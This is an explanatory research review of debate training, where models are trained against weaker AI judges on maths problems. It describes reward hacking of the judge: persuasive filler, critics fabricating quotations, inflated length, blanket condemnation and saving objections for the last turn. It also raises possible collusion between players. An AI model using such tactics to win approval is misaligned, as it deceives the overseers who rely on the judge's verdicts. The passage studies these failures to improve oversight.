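In 2026, two groups went beyond best-of-*N* selection by using reinforcement learning to train models on a weaker judge's verdicts. Both used mathematics problems, which the judge can read in full and on which debate had shown little gain over direct answering before training. In both experiments, the trained model was more accurate when the weak judge also read a critique. But the judge stayed reliable for most of the training in one experiment and became less reliable in the other.

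### The training loop

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and a random half of them was used only for validation.

The proposer writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the critic reads it and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and rules eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training samples several versions of either the solution or the critique and makes the versions with higher rewards more likely in future. About half of each batch trains the proposer and half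 trains the critic. Both roles reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other sources of reward. In the one-player runs, the judge sees the solution without a critique. In the upper reference, a program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the study. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may even lie, as long as this improves the proposer's answers.

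The judge was weaker than the trained model for most of the training. It got 66.7% of the validation problems right when it solved them itself. The model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues define judge hacking as a fall, over the course of training, in the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the answer key. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *FN* the right answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *TN* the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is

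(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when a classifier does well on all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), whereas accuracy can be high for a poor classifier when most cases are of one kind.

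In an invented example, a judge sees 75 right and 25 wrong answers both before and after the model learns to exploit it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 75 | 68 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 25 | 10 | 22 |
| Model's average reward | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Judge accuracy | 83% | 77% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The model's reward rises, but it doesn't answer more questions correctly. Judge accuracy falls by only six points, while the coefficient falls by more than half.

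The coefficient also depends on how often the model is right, which changes during training, but the effect is small over the relevant range. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.52 whether the model is right half or three-quarters of the time. A large fall in the coefficient therefore means the judge has become worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

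### Training with and without a critic

The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on the validation problems.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate's lead of 2.1 points is about 45% of the distance between the one-player runs and the answer key.

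In the one-player runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the Matthews coefficient declined steadily. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar failure in models trained on their own verdicts. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the coefficient held up for much longer. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so cannot know when to stop training. For that developer, accuracy that stays near its peak matters more than a peak two points higher.

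The evidence for the plateau is also stronger than the evidence for the two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The four debate runs also differed in the critic's word limit or prompt. In addition, the method picks the best moment of each run, which favours a curve that stays near its peak for longer, because it has more chances of a lucky high reading. The decline without a critic, by contrast, appeared in every setup the researchers tried.

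The transcripts suggest why. Without a critic, the proposer learned to add persuasive text that did nothing to solve the problem. The most common of these habits appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of testing them. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not develop these habits, and the judge kept working through the mathematics.

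In one debate from late in training, the problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer proposed a minimum after studying a cubic equation that had to have three positive roots. The critic pointed out that at this minimum the equation had only one real root, so no such numbers existed, and the judge ruled against the solution. In other debates, the critic complained about unimportant ambiguities in the wording of problems, which sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

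Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. One version of its prompt included instructions to confirm correct solutions, and another included instructions to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, the critic behaved the same under both prompts because only the reward determined its behavior.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to make the judge harder to exploit without adding an opponent. In one experiment, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the model learned to exploit it faster than before. In another, the proposer had to divide its solution into short numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy and made the decline steeper. Showing the judge more or tidier material did not help, so debate's benefit probably came from having an opponent.

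The critic may also need training. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the one-player runs, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-*N* experiments, however, an ordinary prompted critic brought most of the benefit. The two results are compatible if a fixed critic works until the proposer learns what the critic overlooks. Under best-of-*N*, the proposer cannot learn this because it carries nothing over from one question to the next.

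### Why persuasion spreads across problems

A model trained on an answer key scored far higher on the training problems than on the validation problems, whereas the difference was small for models trained with a judge. The contrast grew when Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size. Their explanation is that an error the judge makes on one problem is likely to recur on others, while a mathematical technique may suit only a few problems.

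The small difference in reward between training and validation problems could mean that the model has learned a general way to win approval, although developers usually take such a difference as a reassuring sign that a model has learned something general. The small difference also suggests that a few problems with unreliable verdicts could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

### A weakened judge and a rebuttal

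Kenton and colleagues made the judge depend more on the debaters by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving a problem itself. Without a rebuttal, this restricted judge's reliability fell faster than the ordinary judge's. With a rebuttal, it fell about as fast as the ordinary judge's did with only a critique, but from a lower starting point. Both the judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy were highest with a solution, critique and rebuttal, lower without the rebuttal, and lowest with the solution alone.

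With the rebuttal, the proposer trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the proposer trained with the ordinary judge and only a critique. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal. These results fit the prediction from complexity theory that extra rounds help a judge that cannot settle the question alone.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. Against the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, for instance by attributing words to the proposer that were not in its solution. A quotation checker like the one in the QuALITY debates could catch these false quotations. In the rebuttal, the proposer responded with heavy emphasis and accusations of its own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal, which Kenton and colleagues treat as tentative support for longer debates.

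The researchers also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Accuracy began much lower but recovered during training to about the usual peak, with and without a critic. Apparently, solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward than defending a false solution. This is a mild test, as they say, because a prompt is easier to override than an aim a model acquired in training.

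### What the critic could not get across

The critic's reward stopped rising early, so Kenton and colleagues checked whether it had reached the limit of its ability. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

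The critic could therefore learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but had difficulty conveying that knowledge to the judge. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from. Elasky and colleagues treat a critic that classifies better than the judge as a sign that debate will help, but this advantage helps little in training if the judge does not respond to the critic.

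This may be one reason accuracy under debate stopped short of the answer-key result, a gap that Kenton and colleagues cannot fully explain. They also tested proposers against critics from different points in the same run. The proposer stopped improving against a given critic about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic stopped somewhat earlier. They saw no clear sign that the two were cycling, with each learning only to beat the other's latest habits.

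### Word limits on the critic

These results depend on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge mistook length for substance. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

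They set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. Proposer accuracy was similar under all three, but the critic was more aggressive with the 150-word limit and occasionally dominated the exchange.

The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to prepare for any objection. This is useful to some extent, since it forces the proposer to write a solution that survives attack. But if the critic wins equally often against right and wrong solutions, the proposer has no incentive to be right. Limiting the critic to 150 words reduces that risk, but some errors take more words than that to explain, so the judge could miss an error that the critic had found.

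### The experiment with open models

Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a similar design with smaller models and got a less reassuring result. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Their weak judge was Llama 3.1 8B. They compared an answer key, a one-player run (which they call consultancy, although the judge asks no questions) and two forms of debate. The shorter debate had a solution and a critique, and the longer one added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

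The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate finished above the one-player run and below the answer-key run, as the researchers had expected. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the four runs finished close together. That judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly before training, so it made almost no errors for a critic to correct.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge got worse. In the longer debate, its accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution emphatically. In the longer debate, it had also learned to hold its criticism until the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less extremely.

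The proposer kept improving even while the judge rejected its correct work. The training compared eight attempts at the same problem, so the proposer could still learn as long as right attempts earned more reward than wrong ones.

Each run used one random seed, so the results cannot separate the effect of the protocol from chance differences between training runs. Wells and colleagues add that they spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the one-player prompt. They did not test a fixed critic, so they cannot say whether training the critic contributed anything. They published the work as a progress update and present it as a sign that debate training can work, not as a measurement of how much better it is.

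### Why the two experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to saturation. Qwen3-30B could already solve most MATH problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited each turn to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to fit its solutions within that limit. In the Gemini experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise the solutions.

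The length of the critiques is probably at least as important. In English, 768 tokens is very roughly 570 words, almost four times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed. Their own critic also overwhelmed the judge when it could write without limit, so the two experiments gave largely similar results for critics that could write at length. The results differed for the proposer, whose accuracy collapsed in the unrestricted Gemini runs but kept rising in the Qwen runs. The cap on length may have prevented a collapse, or the Qwen runs may have ended too early to show one.

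The judges differed as well. Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the trained model, which suggests that the capability gap between them determines how severe it becomes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether this gap or the judge's own quality matters more. He trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics in 12 pairings with various judges, always without a critic. He measured each judge's quality by how often, before training, it rated a random right answer above a random wrong one. He measured the depth of hacking as the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, divided by the largest possible rise.

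Better judges ended up less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the smaller model, the depth of fooling was 0.98 with a Qwen judge of 1.5 billion parameters, 0.82 with 3 billion and 0.37 with 7 billion. The capability gap between judge and model had a weaker correlation with depth (−0.30), which could easily be zero. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner, depending on the threshold.

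Wang says that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve the problems about as well as that model. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model, which is the case that matters for oversight. Size is also an unreliable guide to quality, since judges of seven or eight billion parameters from three model families ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

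The judge with a depth of 0.67 was Llama 3.1 8B, which Wells and colleagues also used as their weak judge. Without a critic, the share of the trained model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 60% to 88%, while the model's accuracy fell slightly from 33% to 30%. With a critic that had the last word, the judge came to reject right answers instead. The prompts and trained models were different, but the contrast suggests that a weak judge comes to side with whichever player has learned to influence it. Adding a critic can then replace wrongly accepted answers with wrongly rejected ones, and the game has to be balanced to avoid both.

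Even a stronger judge does not guarantee that the model will learn. In Wang's experiments, no pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any time, and accuracy fell under weak judges. Training the larger model on an answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake, such as a false sum in the last line, so a filter for strange or manipulative text would have missed them.

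### Whether earlier rankings predicted the outcome

The rankings by judge accuracy before training predicted these results poorly. In the 2024 comparison, debate was little or no better than direct answering on closed questions, and it made the strongest judge less accurate. A developer who relied on that ranking would have had no reason to add a critic, but in training the critic raised the peak slightly and prevented most of the later decline.

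Unlike the training runs, however, the 2024 comparison had debaters defend assigned answers and used much easier mathematics problems. The closest match is the study by Elasky and colleagues, which, like the Gemini runs, used hard mathematics and compared a judge that read only a solution with one that also read a single critique. Adding the critique clearly raised the judge's score for only one of three pairs of models. From these results, one might expect a small benefit for some judges and none for others, which roughly matches debate's effect on peak accuracy. One could not have predicted from them that accuracy would decline without a critic, because that decline appears only once the model has learned to exploit the judge.

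Tests without training gave better evidence about rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, and Kenton and colleagues found none with their ordinary judge. The benefit of rebuttals for a weakened judge was a new finding.

The best-of-*N* experiments by Arcadia Alignment came closer to the main result. On programming questions, adding a critic stopped the judge's selection from making the answers worse. But these experiments suggested that the critic need not be trained, which the Gemini runs contradict, and they did not show that a trained critic could come to dominate the game. The earlier training studies on hidden passages did not reveal that danger either. Their debaters argued for opposite answers under the same rules, so neither had the advantage of attacking a solution that the other had already committed to.

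None of this properly tests whether rankings predict training outcomes. A proper test would require measuring several protocols with the same judge, model and problems, then training a model under each, with several seeds, and comparing the two rankings. The most informative starting measurements would probably be the reward gap and how quickly it shrinks when the players try harder to win. Kenton and colleagues suspect that how fast the judge declines matters more than its starting level. Their evidence is that the weakened judge with a rebuttal started lower than the ordinary judge but declined no faster.

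### Tasks without an answer key

All of these training runs used maths problems whose final answers a program can check. Developers would use debate for tasks without such answers, such as summarising a long record of an AI agent's work or choosing a direction for research. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to detect persuasive but wrong arguments in these tasks. They suggest a trial in which a smaller model trains with a weaker judge, and a much stronger judge is used in place of the answer key. That trial would still miss any error that neither judge detects.

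Even in mathematics, the score counts only final answers, so a model can earn full marks with faulty reasoning. This also makes the judge's task harder, because after the critic exposes a mistake, the judge still has to decide whether the final answer is right and may have to solve the problem to find out. Judging the reasoning would be closer to what debate was designed for, since the judge could stop once it had confirmed the mistake.

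Other forms of debate may fail in training for different reasons. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained players for prover-estimator games, in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims. The players settled on strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no useful information.

Debate training also assumes that both players try to win. Two copies of a model that already aimed to deceive its developers could cooperate to mislead the judge, and the transcript might look like an ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues intend the method for models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and expect the competition for reward to keep them from learning to collude. Their experiments did not test this, because the misleading prompts instructed each player to deceive the judge but not to cooperate with the other.
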